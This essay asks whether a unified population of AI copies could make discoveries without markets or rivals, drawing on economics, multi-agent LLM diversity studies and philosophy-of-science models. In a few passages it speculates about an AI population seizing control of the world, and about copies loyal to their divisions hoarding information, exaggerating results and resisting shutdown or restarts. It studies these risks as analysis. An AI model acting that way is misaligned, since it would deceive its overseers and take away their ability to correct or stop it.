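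Branwen, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a market only compares the offers people bring to it. People have to think of those offers first, often inside firms, which mostly run on commands. Branwen describes the combination as learning on two levels. The inner level plans quickly and learns a lot from each case, but it aims at a stand-in, such as the number of daily users, instead of the real goal, and can pursue the wrong thing for a long time. The outer level is slow and wasteful, but it measures what finally counts, which for a company is whether it goes bankrupt.

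A firm would learn very little from bankruptcy alone. Its managers make millions of decisions over many years, and they can't tell from the firm's survival or failure whether they hired the wrong accountant or chose the wrong city. Researchers at DeepMind combined frequent feedback with selection by final results when they trained 30 AI agents to play capture-the-flag in a video game. During matches, each agent learned from the points it earned. Between matches, the training program replaced weak agents with altered versions of better ones, and it also changed how they valued the points. Because the program judged agents by wins, it would soon replace one that earned many points while its team lost.

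A firm that can suspend its own checks may do so just when they are most useful, as another of Branwen's examples suggests. Researchers gave people who could no longer feel pain, including leprosy patients, gloves and socks that warned them of dangerous heat or pressure. The patients ignored the warnings. When the researchers added electric shocks, patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again.

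Branwen concludes that firms can rely less on the outer check of bankruptcy as their planning improves, but should not do without it while their internal goals differ at all from the real one. His example of an economy without this check is the USSR. This claim is narrower than the Austrians', because bankruptcy only tests and selects firms. The firms themselves have to supply the variation, and bankruptcy does not show what platinum is worth. Branwen also admits that bankruptcy works poorly at present. Large companies can take decades to fail, luck or government may decide which ones do, and successful companies cannot reproduce themselves. AI firms could reproduce themselves, so selection might be much stronger among them than among human firms, provided there were many of them.

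### A thousand copies, with and without outsiders

Suppose a firm of 1,000 copies makes fire blankets from the heat-resistant fibre. A heavy blanket costs 40 credits to make and a light one costs 30. Users find the heavy blanket awkward and value it at only 35 credits, while they value the light one at 50. Every copy mistakenly believes that the heavy blanket is worth 60 credits to users and the light one 25, so the firm makes 100,000 heavy blankets a year and no light ones.

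If the firm has customers and rivals, some other company with a different hunch will probably sell a light blanket, perhaps for 45 credits, and customers will switch. The copies can then buy one, take it apart and change their own production, probably faster than a human firm could. If they refuse to change, the firm eventually goes bankrupt and other people get the fibre.

If the firm has customers but no rivals, it finds that nobody will pay 60 credits. It cuts the price to 35 and loses 500,000 credits a year. The copies now know they were wrong about heavy blankets, but they have no sales figures for light ones and may simply leave the business. A well-run firm would test its other beliefs too. If it made 1,000 light blankets and sold them for the expected 25 credits each, it would lose only 5,000 credits, but some copy would have to think of the experiment first.

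Now suppose there are no outsiders, and the firm makes blankets only for its own buildings. The copies value each heavy blanket at 60 credits in the accounts because they think it is worth that much. The accounts show a gain of 2 million credits a year, while the firm is losing 500,000. A second opinion from another copy does not help. A laboratory can burn both blankets and confirm that the heavy one withstands more heat, but that was not in dispute. Fires will do more damage than they should, and a careful copy might trace this to the weight of the blankets. But a big firm could bear the loss for decades without anyone investigating.

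If one firm ran the whole economy, it could still learn from physical tests whether its products worked, and from any human customers whether people liked them. But no outsider could try what the firm had rejected. Patel suggests that a firm might run an evolutionary contest among its departments, giving more capital and computing power to those that perform well. But if the central mind decides what counts as performing well, departments will win by meeting its standard, even if that standard is a poor one, such as the weight of the blankets they make.

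This weakness would matter more to an AI population running the world than to one trying to seize it. *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues for keeping AI decentralised, but concedes that taking over the world does not require solving the problem of central planning. It notes that many governments hold on to territory they mismanage badly. During a takeover attempt, the people resisting the AI population would also be its rivals, and would expose some of its mistakes.

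### Whether one mind needs prices

*Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a unified AI would have no use for a market. It replies to Séb Krier, who had written that most innovations come from organisations and markets and not from a lone genius. The essay attributes this to human limits. People need prices because wants and production methods are dispersed and hidden, and they need contracts because they cannot verify one another's commitments. AI minds, the essay argues, could divide, merge and copy skills like files, and a single intelligence that could observe all its own parts would no more need internal trade than the two halves of a brain do. It adds that the same few general models already lead at nearly every task, although one might have expected a separate specialist for each.

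Several readers of the essay doubted that the copies would stay so easy to merge. Copies that learn by changing their weights may become incompatible, and a copy that learns by reading can hold only so much text at once. If each job needs its own background information, the copies would become separate specialists again instead of acting as a single mind. The author replied that copies could exchange summaries, and that most jobs need little background, since people usually become competent within three years. The author is probably right that AIs will share knowledge much better than people do, and at least one critic agreed.

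Scarcity is a more serious difficulty. A unified mind has a limited supply of fibre and must still decide how much to use for brake pads and how much for blankets. Even if it never trades, it needs prices in Lange's wider sense, meaning the terms on which alternatives are available. It can calculate these prices only from the uses it knows about and what it believes they are worth. Perfect communication would not have helped the blanket firm, because every copy had the same wrong figures.

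Alex Chalmers argues the opposite in *AI won’t fix central planning* (2026), written for the Cosmos Institute. Chalmers retells Kirzner's story about a mother who pays five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child. The toy is marbles in a plastic container, which she could have made at home for less than a dollar. She had all the information, but it had not prompted her to act. Chalmers argues that a system could likewise have every fact about an economy and miss what to do with them. Chalmers also agrees with those who think entrepreneurs create the knowledge of what to do by acting.

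Chalmers's main example is the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979. The company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but its co-founder Akio Morita had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach and went ahead over his colleagues' objections. This is good evidence that surveys cannot measure a want that people have yet to form, but weaker evidence that discovery needs a market inside the organisation, because Morita could overrule everyone else at Sony. An AI firm with outside customers could do the same if it let one copy spend the firm's money on an idea the other copies rejected. But Sony alone could not replace all the other founders who had strong hunches, most of whom we never hear about because they were wrong.

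Chalmers also says that the burden of proof lies with those who think AI could replace the price system. That is reasonable when someone proposes to abolish markets, because doing so would be hard to reverse. But it is a poor rule for judging how dangerous an AI population might be, because the harmful mistake in that case would be to assume that the population could not make discoveries.

*The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026), by the AI developer Thinking Machines, also makes the Austrian argument. It attributes the failure of central planning to the nature of productive knowledge, not to a lack of intelligence. The company describes this knowledge as tacit, local and short-lived, and says it belongs to those who acquired it through their work, like a shopkeeper who keeps rearranging the shelves. DBx (2026) quoted the passage on the economics blog Cafe Hayek and added that AI can no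 more replace markets than an abacus can. The company is more careful, granting that intelligence alone is enough in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and easy to state and nothing relevant is hidden.

Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this view, because it sells tools that let each customer adapt a model. Its argument also shows less than it may seem to, because the shopkeeper's knowledge is only a reason to have someone in the shop, and that might well be a copy of the same AI.

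The case against internal markets therefore holds only if everything a unified population needs to know is either already somewhere among its copies or can be learned from experiments they would think of and agree to run. The case for prices can't rest only on the premise that people must act in order to learn, since a single owner can act. It holds only if some discoveries also depend on separate owners, who really want different things and can back a plan that everyone else rejects. Chalmers argues well for the need to act but mostly assumes the need for separate owners.

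### Coding and processing what people know

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) examines how AI might shift decisions towards the centre of a business. In its model, either headquarters or the local managers can own the business's assets. A café manager who owns the ovens has a stronger reason to study local tastes, because the knowledge would still be profitable after a quarrel with headquarters. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and a manager acting alone could get a share α of the value before multiplication. With two managers, central ownership always does better if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, for instance, central ownership does better whenever coordination raises the value of effort by more than 60 per cent.

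AI gives headquarters an advantage by turning local know-how into data that headquarters can own and by letting headquarters process more data at once. This advantage should be larger in a firm of copies, because a copy may not need to own an oven to study local tastes and has no outside job it could threaten to leave for.

Coding a manager's know-how only transfers existing knowledge. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig include in the same channel what they call machine-native knowledge, patterns that no human could feasibly list, such as those AI uses to predict the shapes of proteins. Finding these patterns is discovery in the full sense. Processing can also produce discoveries by combining facts from different places. If staff at one depot know that a lorry will return half empty, and staff at another know that they have surplus stock, only someone who sees both facts can spot a cheap delivery.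 Both channels, however, work on records of things that already exist, and there were no records of Walkman sales before 1979.

The evidence in the paper concerns who makes decisions and how large firms grow. In the 1980s, for example, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and which biscuits to promote, and its co-founder said a manager's job was to carry out the plan. Such a system may sell more biscuits, but it gives a manager little chance to try an odd idea. The paper concedes that local decisions may have the advantage in periods of innovation or uncertainty.

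### What separate stakes would cost

A unified firm could try to restore some rivalry by dividing itself. Suppose the blanket firm, still selling to outside customers, splits into ten divisions of 100 copies each. Each division keeps what it earns and may refuse the others' requests. The benefit, according to Drago and Laine, is that agents with different goals take different paths and so come across different information. One division might then discover that people like light blankets.

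Replacing a heavy blanket with a light one is worth 25 credits to the firm and its customers together. If the division told the others immediately, the total gain would be 2.5 million credits a year. A division that cares about its own earnings will keep quiet, and the gain will be only 250,000 credits a year until the others catch up. A year of secrecy would therefore cost 2.25 million credits. Rivalry would still be worth having if a united firm would have needed more than eleven extra months to make the discovery.

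The firm could try to avoid the secrecy by treating the contest as a game, in which copies compete for their divisions but still want the whole firm to succeed. They would then share the secret at once and close their own division if the central mind asked. The firm would stay united, but it could call off any experiment that most copies thought foolish, much as the patients switched off their shocks.

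Training the copies to care about their own divisions would make the contest real. Nobody knows how strong these loyalties would be, and a copy might treat its division's profit as just another task. If the copies did become loyal, they would have reasons to hoard information, exaggerate their results and resist having their divisions shut down, which is the principal-agent problem that Patel's firm was supposed to escape. Divisions with their own interests might also make separate deals with people, including those who wanted to limit the firm's power. The firm could restart every copy from the original weights once a year, but it would lose whatever the divisions had learned and could not write down. Any copy that cared about its division would also have a reason to prevent the restart.

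## Copies of one model asked for research ideas

The blanket firm went wrong because all its copies shared one mistaken belief. Researchers can measure how alike the copies of a real model are by giving many of them the same open-ended task and comparing the answers. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, collecting more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 machine learning topics, such as robotics and causal reasoning.

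In the basic set-up, three copies of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 discussed a topic for several rounds and then wrote one proposal, with a hypothesis, a method and a plan of experiments. Chen and colleagues ran 50 sessions on each of 20 topics, so each setting yielded 1,000 proposals. Copies in one session did not see work from another. All the copies had the same weights, but their instructions varied by group. Some groups played first-year PhD students with no senior member. In others, a senior leader assigned directions to two collaborators, researchers of mixed seniority worked together, or experts came from different fields. In a fifth kind of group, all three copies played senior researchers without separate roles.

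### Measuring variety

Chen and colleagues measured variety mainly with the *Vendi score*, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng adapted from ecology in *The Vendi Score* (2022). A program first turns each of the n proposals into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then works out how similar each pair is, with 1 for identical texts and 0 for unrelated ones, and enters the results in a square table, K. Dividing K by n and calculating its eigenvalues gives n numbers, λ₁ to λₙ, which are never negative and add up to 1. They show how far the proposals spread out in different directions. The score is

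Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The score ranges from 1, when all the proposals are identical (one eigenvalue is 1 and the others are 0), to n, when no two have anything in common (every eigenvalue is 1/n). *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) therefore describes it as an effective number of distinct items. The score matches human judgement fairly well. When five doctoral students in AI compared pairs of proposal sets without knowing which groups had written them, it agreed with the majority 87 per cent of the time.

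The score is still not a count of ideas. Two proposals with a similarity of 0.7 score only about 1.5, even if a reader would call them different ideas. Fifty proposals with a similarity of 0.8 between every pair would score about 3.5. A score of 3 for 50 sessions therefore doesn't mean that they produced only three ideas, and the score is more useful for comparing one kind of group with another.

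### Juniors and experts

The Vendi scores below cover all 20 topics together. The other columns are marks out of 10 that DeepSeek-V3 itself gave to 60 proposals from each kind of group.

| Group | Vendi score | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year PhD students | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| Leader with two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
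| Senior researchers without roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

The experts from different fields produced the proposals that were most alike. On neuroscience, they kept combining the same three themes: models that link several scales, such as molecules and thought; changes in the connections between brain cells; and medical use. The juniors' titles covered attention, the replay of memories during learning, and new ways to train neural networks. Chen and colleagues think that the experts settled on safe generalities. In groups with a leader, collaborators opened by agreeing with an earlier speaker in about 61 per cent of sessions and opened with an objection in fewer than 1 per cent.

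The less varied groups mostly got higher marks for quality. Chen and colleagues call the juniors' loss of quality modest compared with their gain in variety, but points on a ten-point scale and Vendi scores have no common unit. More surprisingly, the juniors got the lowest marks for novelty even though their proposals varied most. A judge who reads one proposal at a time can't see that 49 other sessions have written something very similar. If a unified AI population used its own model to decide which groups to fund, these marks would lead it to favour those with the most similar ideas.

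Pooling the topics also affects the ranking. Someone running 50 sessions on a single problem cares about variety within that topic, where the differences are smaller. Juniors averaged 2.75 within topics, and experts from different fields averaged 2.20. Senior researchers without roles score about 3.1 in most of the study's tables, ahead of the juniors, although one comparison implies a score of only 1.7. The evidence that juniors vary more than experts from different fields is therefore stronger than the evidence that they vary more than everyone else.

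### The group or the model

Chen and colleagues also increased the groups from three agents to seven, and the Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. They take this to mean that new agents increasingly repeat what the others offer. But each session produces one proposal regardless of group size, so both group sizes produced 50 proposals per topic. If the four extra agents had made no difference, the score per agent would still have fallen to 0.44. The total score is more informative, and it rose only 7 per cent, from 3.09 to 3.32, with more than twice as many agents. Adding agents to a session evidently adds little diversity, but this comparison doesn't show what running more sessions would add.

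The study's main conclusion is that variety is lost mostly because of how agents interact, not because of any deficiency in the model. Good evidence supports part of this. Groups with the same weights scored quite differently depending on how they were organised. In a test that also varied temperature, the setting for how randomly a model picks its words, whether a group had a leader explained 42 per cent of the variation in scores, while temperature explained only 14 per cent. When copies playing senior researchers talked as equals, they were slightly more varied than copies playing juniors, so expertise alone was not the problem. This is encouraging for a unified AI population, which can reorganise itself more easily than retrain itself.

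The evidence that the model matters less is weaker. Chen and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 46 per cent below DeepSeek-V3 in the same kind of group, which would be a large effect of the model. But they seem to have compared different kinds of group. The GPT-5.1 agents played interdisciplinary experts, while other tables give the DeepSeek score of 3.09 for researchers without roles. Against DeepSeek's interdisciplinary groups, the gap would be about 24 per cent, and the two models' junior groups did not differ significantly. Chen and colleagues also grant that heavily trained models such as GPT-5.1 may be narrow in a way that reorganising the group cannot fully overcome. A bad arrangement can clearly waste a model's variety, but this does not show that rearranging the group can produce ideas the model would never otherwise generate.

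### How alike models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from chatbot users, chose 100 of them and had each language model in the study answer every one 50 times. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth. Jiang and colleagues warn that a mixture of models may therefore offer less variety than it seems to.

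*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that these figures exaggerate the problem. The original study compared its results with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers containing different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

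Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted answers by content. They asked 15 models for metaphors about time, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Others compared it to a pickpocket, a glacier or a calligrapher. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a human group for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that most participants had used AI to write them. Their count does show that copies can agree most of the time and still occasionally produce something else. A large population might benefit from those rare answers.

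Long conversations do not seem to bring out this hidden variety. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds with no topic or goal. They repeated this three times with each of five models. The copies kept using new words, but what they said stayed close in meaning to where they had begun, which the researchers call *semantic collapse*. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length ranged more widely.

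The researchers then tried 13 remedies, including different personas, more agents, mixed models and random interruptions, but none reliably restored coherent variety. Raising the temperature to its highest setting made one model's vocabulary 36 times as large but narrowed its range of meanings. Training another model to be more varied made its conversations differ from one another, but mainly because each degenerated into different nonsense. A single model talking to itself also levelled off, which suggests that interaction between agents is not the only cause.

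This is weak evidence about discovery, because the copies had nothing to find out and received no outside information. A copy running a factory, by contrast, would see machine readings and customers' orders. Kong and colleagues say they did not test whether groups of models produce new knowledge. Their results are better evidence against expecting an isolated population to reach new ideas through discussion alone.

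### When every copy misses the same idea

Suppose 1,000 copies each have an independent 0.1 per cent chance of finding the idea that would solve a problem. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

Now suppose that no copy can find the solution to half of all problems, while on the other half each copy has a 0.2 per cent chance. Averaged over all problems, each copy is as good as before. The population succeeds on 86 per cent of the problems it can solve, but on only 43 per cent of all problems. With 10,000 copies, the first population would almost always succeed, while the second would succeed 50 per cent of the time, and adding more copies would not raise that figure.

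A single copy solves one problem in 1,000 in both of these populations, so a developer who tested copies one at a time could not tell the two apart. To see the difference, the developer would have to give many copies the same problems and check whether they fail on the same ones. Tests of individual ability are therefore a poor guide to what a million copies could discover.

Real blind spots may make a solution very unlikely to be found, but not impossible. If each copy had one chance in a million of finding it, a thousand copies would almost certainly miss it, but a million would find it 63 per cent of the time. The pickpocket and glacier metaphors suggest that some unusual ideas are rare in this way. More copies would then help, provided that the population could recognise one good unusual idea among a million proposals.

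### Ways to restore variety

Chen and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, with mixed results. They used a method from human management in which each member of a group writes down ideas alone before the discussion. It raised GPT-5.1's score from 1.66 in the study's standard discussion to 2.53, but discussions in which every agent saw everything from the start scored 2.82. When DeepSeek-V3 played senior researchers, writing alone first lowered the score from 3.13 to 2.67, and when it played juniors, the method made almost no difference.

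Completely separate copies can produce even less varied ideas. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, asked models for products that college students might buy for under $50. They measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between ideas. When OpenAI's GPT-4o listed many ideas in each session, the diversity score was 0.679, but it fell sharply when each idea came from a separate session. The likely reason is that a copy writing a list can see what it has already suggested, while separate copies all give the answer the model is most likely to produce. Isolation preserves the differences between people, but copies of one model differ little to begin with. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes separate sessions as less varied than separate people.

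A little central planning works much better. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, had a model name five broad directions for a task and assigned 30 of its 150 answers to each. They also told the model to make each answer stand out from others it might give. Together, these steps increased the average distance between answers by 0.13 to 0.25, depending on the model. They used about 1.6 times as much text for GPT-5.4. The instruction to stand out added only 0.04 to 0.06 by itself. About seven guided answers matched 150 unguided ones on a measure of how evenly answers covered the possible themes.

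This result counts against the idea that only rivals will search in different places. A planner who doesn't know the answer can still divide up the search. However, the tasks were short stories, slogans and new uses for everyday objects, and the same model named the directions. If the model had never generated the idea that steelworks slag might make good fibre, it probably would not have named waste materials as a direction.

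Giving the copies different information could make their ideas more varied. Terwiesch and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ideas became more varied when they gave it different personas or design constraints, such as a product that had to fold flat into an envelope. Giving it random Shakespeare sonnets helped much less. Asking it to solve problems that students had noticed was particularly effective. The students contributed their own observations, whereas the persona of a night-shift nurse only draws on what the model already knows about nurses. Copies doing different jobs would also notice different things, and could do so without human help.

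The copies would then have to consult one another widely, which current models do badly without help. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent repeatedly passed sums to one of two colleagues, one right 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The agents often settled on one colleague within a few rounds and kept to it, even when it was the worse one. In another test, ten copies of a small model held different documents, only some of which helped to answer the question. Copies told to balance familiar colleagues against untried ones did worse than if they had picked at random. They did much better when a formula chose for them, adding a bonus for colleagues whose usefulness was still uncertain. The questions had known answers, so the experiment tested whether copies could find existing knowledge, not whether they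 could create new knowledge.

Of the remedies, mixing models most directly addresses a shared blind spot. If copies of a second model, equally able but with unrelated blind spots, replace half of the 1,000 copies in the worked example, the chance of success rises from 43 to 53 per cent and the ceiling rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Neither figure changes if both models have the same blind spots.

Mixing different models improved results in some tests but not all. When Chen and colleagues combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 in junior groups, the average score rose from 2.75 to 3.40, with gains on 19 of the 20 topics. In a smaller test, mixing raised the score of interdisciplinary groups by 34 per cent but lowered that of juniors by 4 per cent. These percentages are less reliable because they compare five topics for the mixed groups with 20 for the others. Terwiesch and colleagues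 pooled ideas from four companies' models and got a diversity of 0.763, close to the students' 0.773. The best single model reached 0.756 and the four averaged about 0.74, so pooling mainly saved them from having to know which model was best. A unified AI population could do the same only by giving up its identical weights and training or obtaining other models.

Terwiesch and colleagues also found that asking the model for more ideas widened their range, which was still growing between 100 and 1,000 ideas. The model still had difficulty producing some of the students' ideas. Those ideas appealed less to potential customers on average, so missing most of them probably mattered little. But the customers only said what they would buy, and such answers can mislead, as when Sony's surveys found no demand for the Walkman.

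None of these remedies is rivalry in the Austrian sense. Working apart, dividing up directions, handing out different information and mixing models all produce variation, but no copy acts on a plan that could defeat another's. Choi et al.'s formula comes closest because it adds testing and selection. Colleagues who give useful answers tend to receive more questions, but those who give bad answers lose nothing they care about. The instruction to stand out makes copies avoid crowded ideas, much as poor profits make sellers avoid crowded trades, but it does so without any contest between the copies.

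Telling a group's members to think differently keeps their ideas varied only until the group has to choose among them. Each of Chen and colleagues' sessions ended with a single proposal, so any other direction that came up had to be merged into it or dropped. A unified population could write up every idea with little effort but would not have the resources to test them all, so it might still lose much of its variety when choosing which to try.

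## Models of scientists who share one aim

A population of AI copies that has thousands of ideas but can test only some of them has to decide how many copies should work on each. Philosophers of science have studied this decision with small mathematical models of research communities. The scientists in these models often share one aim, as the copies in a unified AI population do, so the models can help show whether rivalry gives a group anything that a sensible division of work would not.

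### Truth-seekers and prize-seekers

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who all want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Any one chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so every chemist uses X-rays. Unluckily, only model-building would have worked, so they never find the structure. In a neighbouring country, the chemists care only about winning a prize. They split between the two methods, because a chemist using a crowded method has little chance of winning.

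Real science has a custom with a similar effect. The first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and those close behind get almost none. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) explains this custom as a way of spreading effort among research programmes so that society gains as much as possible.

As an invented example, suppose 100 researchers can choose between two methods. Method A succeeds with probability 0.6n/(n + 10) if n people work on it, and method B with probability 0.3n/(n + 10). The methods succeed or fail independently. One person working alone would have a 5.5 per cent chance with A and a 2.7 per cent chance with B. Each extra person adds less than the one before, and no number of people can raise A's chance above 60 per cent or B's above 30.

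| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 54.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| 70 | 30 | 52.5% | 22.5% | 63.2% |
| 60 | 40 | 51.4% | 24.0% | 63.1% |
| 50 | 50 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 62.5% |

If truth-seekers each pick the method more likely to succeed, they all join A, and the group has a 55 per cent chance of success. Moving 40 of them to B lowers A's chance by only three percentage points and raises the group's chance to 63 per cent. Kitcher simplifies his algebra by assuming that the two methods cannot both succeed, which would make the group's chance 75 per cent for the same split.

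Now suppose that each method that works brings a prize to one of its users, drawn by lot. With everyone on A, each researcher has about a 0.55 per cent chance of a prize, but the first to move to B would have a 2.7 per cent chance. Researchers keep moving until the chances are equal, which happens with 70 on A and 30 on B. The best possible split is 67 to 33, so selfish researchers come very close to it.

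A planner who knew the two formulas could assign the same split without any prize. The truth-seekers could also reach it without a planner if each wanted the community to find the truth, which Kitcher distinguishes from wanting to find it oneself. They would then consider how much their own work adds to the group's chance of success. The hundredth person on A adds 0.05 of a percentage point, while the first person on B adds about 1.2. Kitcher regards this kind of altruism as an ideal that real scientists only approximate, and the hope of a prize can make up for the lack of it.

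A unified AI population comes much closer to the ideal, but its copies still have to take one another's work into account. If a developer gave 100 copies the problem separately and told each to use the best method, they would probably all choose A, like the truth-seekers.

A planner does better than the prize-seekers when a method achieves almost nothing until enough people work on it. A single researcher who leaves A for such a method gains nothing, so a large community of prize-seekers can remain stuck on A. Kitcher suggests that laboratories can solve this problem, because a director can move a whole team at once. A unified population could move any number of copies at once.

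Competition for credit may also leave false findings unchecked, because rewarding only the first person to report a finding gives others little reason to check it. *Novelty versus Replicability* objects that the case for this priority rule depends on strong assumptions about whether other scientists can repeat the first findings. A planner can get findings checked by assigning some copies to repeat the experiments.

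### A method that is not on the list

An Austrian economist would answer that the example assumes researchers already know which methods exist and how likely each is to succeed, when they would have to discover both. The engineers' handbook in Lange's economy similarly listed the ways of spinning fibre in advance. Kitcher admits that knowing the probabilities is an idealisation, but he thinks philosophers commonly idealise evidence in this way.

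Suppose a method C that nobody has thought of would succeed with probability 0.9n/(n + 10) if n people worked on it. Without C, the group's chance of success cannot exceed 72 per cent, however many people work on A and B. A group of 100 researchers with 60 on A, 30 on B and 10 on C would have a 79 per cent chance, which is higher than a million AI copies could reach if they all overlooked C.

This is a good objection to the planner, but it also applies to the prize-seekers. They choose from the same list, so they do not find method C in this model either. Anyone who happens to think of C does have a strong reason to try it, because the first person to do so would have an 8 per cent chance of a prize, compared with 0.75 per cent on A or B. But a copy with the same idea and a shared aim would also have a strong reason, because its work would add about 3 percentage points to the population's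 chance. The practical difference is that a prize-seeker can start without persuading anyone else.

Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticised Kitcher's and Strevens's models, and in *Division of Cognitive Labor* Weisberg proposes a model without the list. It represents research approaches as points on a landscape, each with its own payoff. The scientists do not know the landscape at first and have to explore it. This is closer to the Austrian problem, although the modeller still decides in advance which approaches exist and what they are worth.

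Misjudging a method is much less harmful than not knowing about it. Suppose everyone believes that B's formula is 0.03n/(n + 10), a tenth of its true value. A planner with this belief would still put six people on B, because the last few people on A add so little. The group's real chance would then be 59 per cent. Prize-seekers with the same belief would all stay on A, since the first to leave would expect only a 0.27 per cent chance of a prize, and the group's real chance would be 55 per cent. Rivals would do better than this if some of them disagreed about B, but copies with the same weights and information may not disagree.

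### When sharing results does harm

The researchers in Kitcher's model know the odds from the start. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, studies researchers who have to learn the odds by trying things. He borrows his *bandit* model, named after slot machines, from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

In his example, doctors can use an old treatment, whose success rate they know, or a new one that may be better or worse. Each doctor starts with a belief between 0 and 1 that the new treatment is better, and uses the new treatment if that belief is above 0.5. They treat some patients and tell certain colleagues the results. Everyone then updates their belief by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and chooses again. If all the doctors return to the old treatment, learning stops, because they get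 no more evidence about the new one.

Suppose four doctors put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and it really is better. Only the last two doctors think it is more likely than not to be better, so only they try it. Both get unlucky results, each of which has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. This would happen 16 per cent of the time. If all four doctors see both results, their beliefs fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, so nobody uses the new treatment again and nobody discovers the mistake. But if the most confident doctor had seen only their own result, their belief would have fallen only to about 0.56, and they would have tried the treatment again.

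Zollman simulated groups with different communication networks 10,000 times each. In a ring, each agent sees the results of two neighbours, while in a complete network everyone sees everything. The ring settled on the better treatment more often but took much longer. A ring with one member connected to everyone fell between the two on both measures. Zollman also tried every possible network of up to six agents and found the same trade-off between reliability and speed. To find out why, he compared the complete six-agent network with the most reliable one. After disappointing results, four times as many agents changed treatment in the complete network. When only one agent was still using the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to abandon it in the next round.

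Zollman offers this as an alternative to Kitcher's prize. His agents all honestly pursue what they think best, and the group keeps several options open without rivalry because its members know different things. A unified AI population could do the same by limiting which results each copy saw, even though fast communication is supposed to be one of its strengths.

### How often the effect occurs

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the advantage of sharing less was usually very small or absent. Zollman had made the two options extremely hard to tell apart, giving the old one a success rate of 50 per cent and the new one 50.1 per cent. With ten agents who each made 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded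 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent.

The advantage also shrinks as groups grow. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better option in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring in all of them. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network, a delay few organisations would accept to avoid a failure rate below one per cent.

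Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that restricting communication helps only when good evidence is scarce, whether because the options are nearly equal, the group is small or each round produces little data. Even then, they suggest, it is better for a community to demand more data before it drops a theory, or to have some members keep testing the option that looks worse. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, connected groups did better than rings once the agents experimented often enough.

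These results all favour a large AI population, which could collect a lot of data and order some copies to continue with an unpopular option. It could also give those copies beliefs that are hard to shift. Zollman found in 2010 that such beliefs have a similar effect to limiting information. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* describes such methods as examples of the principle that groups do better when something keeps their solutions varied for a while before they agree.

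However, two of Zollman's assumptions may fail for copies of one model. His agents start with randomly different beliefs, which is why someone nearly always tries the new option. If every copy starts out 49% confident that the new option is better, none will try it, whatever the shape of the network. The agents' results are also independent, so bad luck averages out as the group grows. If all the copies design an experiment with the same mistake, more trials will make them more confident in the wrong answer.

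The history of stomach ulcers, which Zollman uses as an example, may include a mistake of this kind. On the usual account, doctors gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers mainly because of a large 1950s study by the gastroenterologist Palmer. Palmer examined samples from over 1,000 patients, but he used a stain that shows the bacterium poorly, so a larger sample would not have helped. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, re-examine whether the study had that influence, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence for the model.

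### Copies of a model in similar tests

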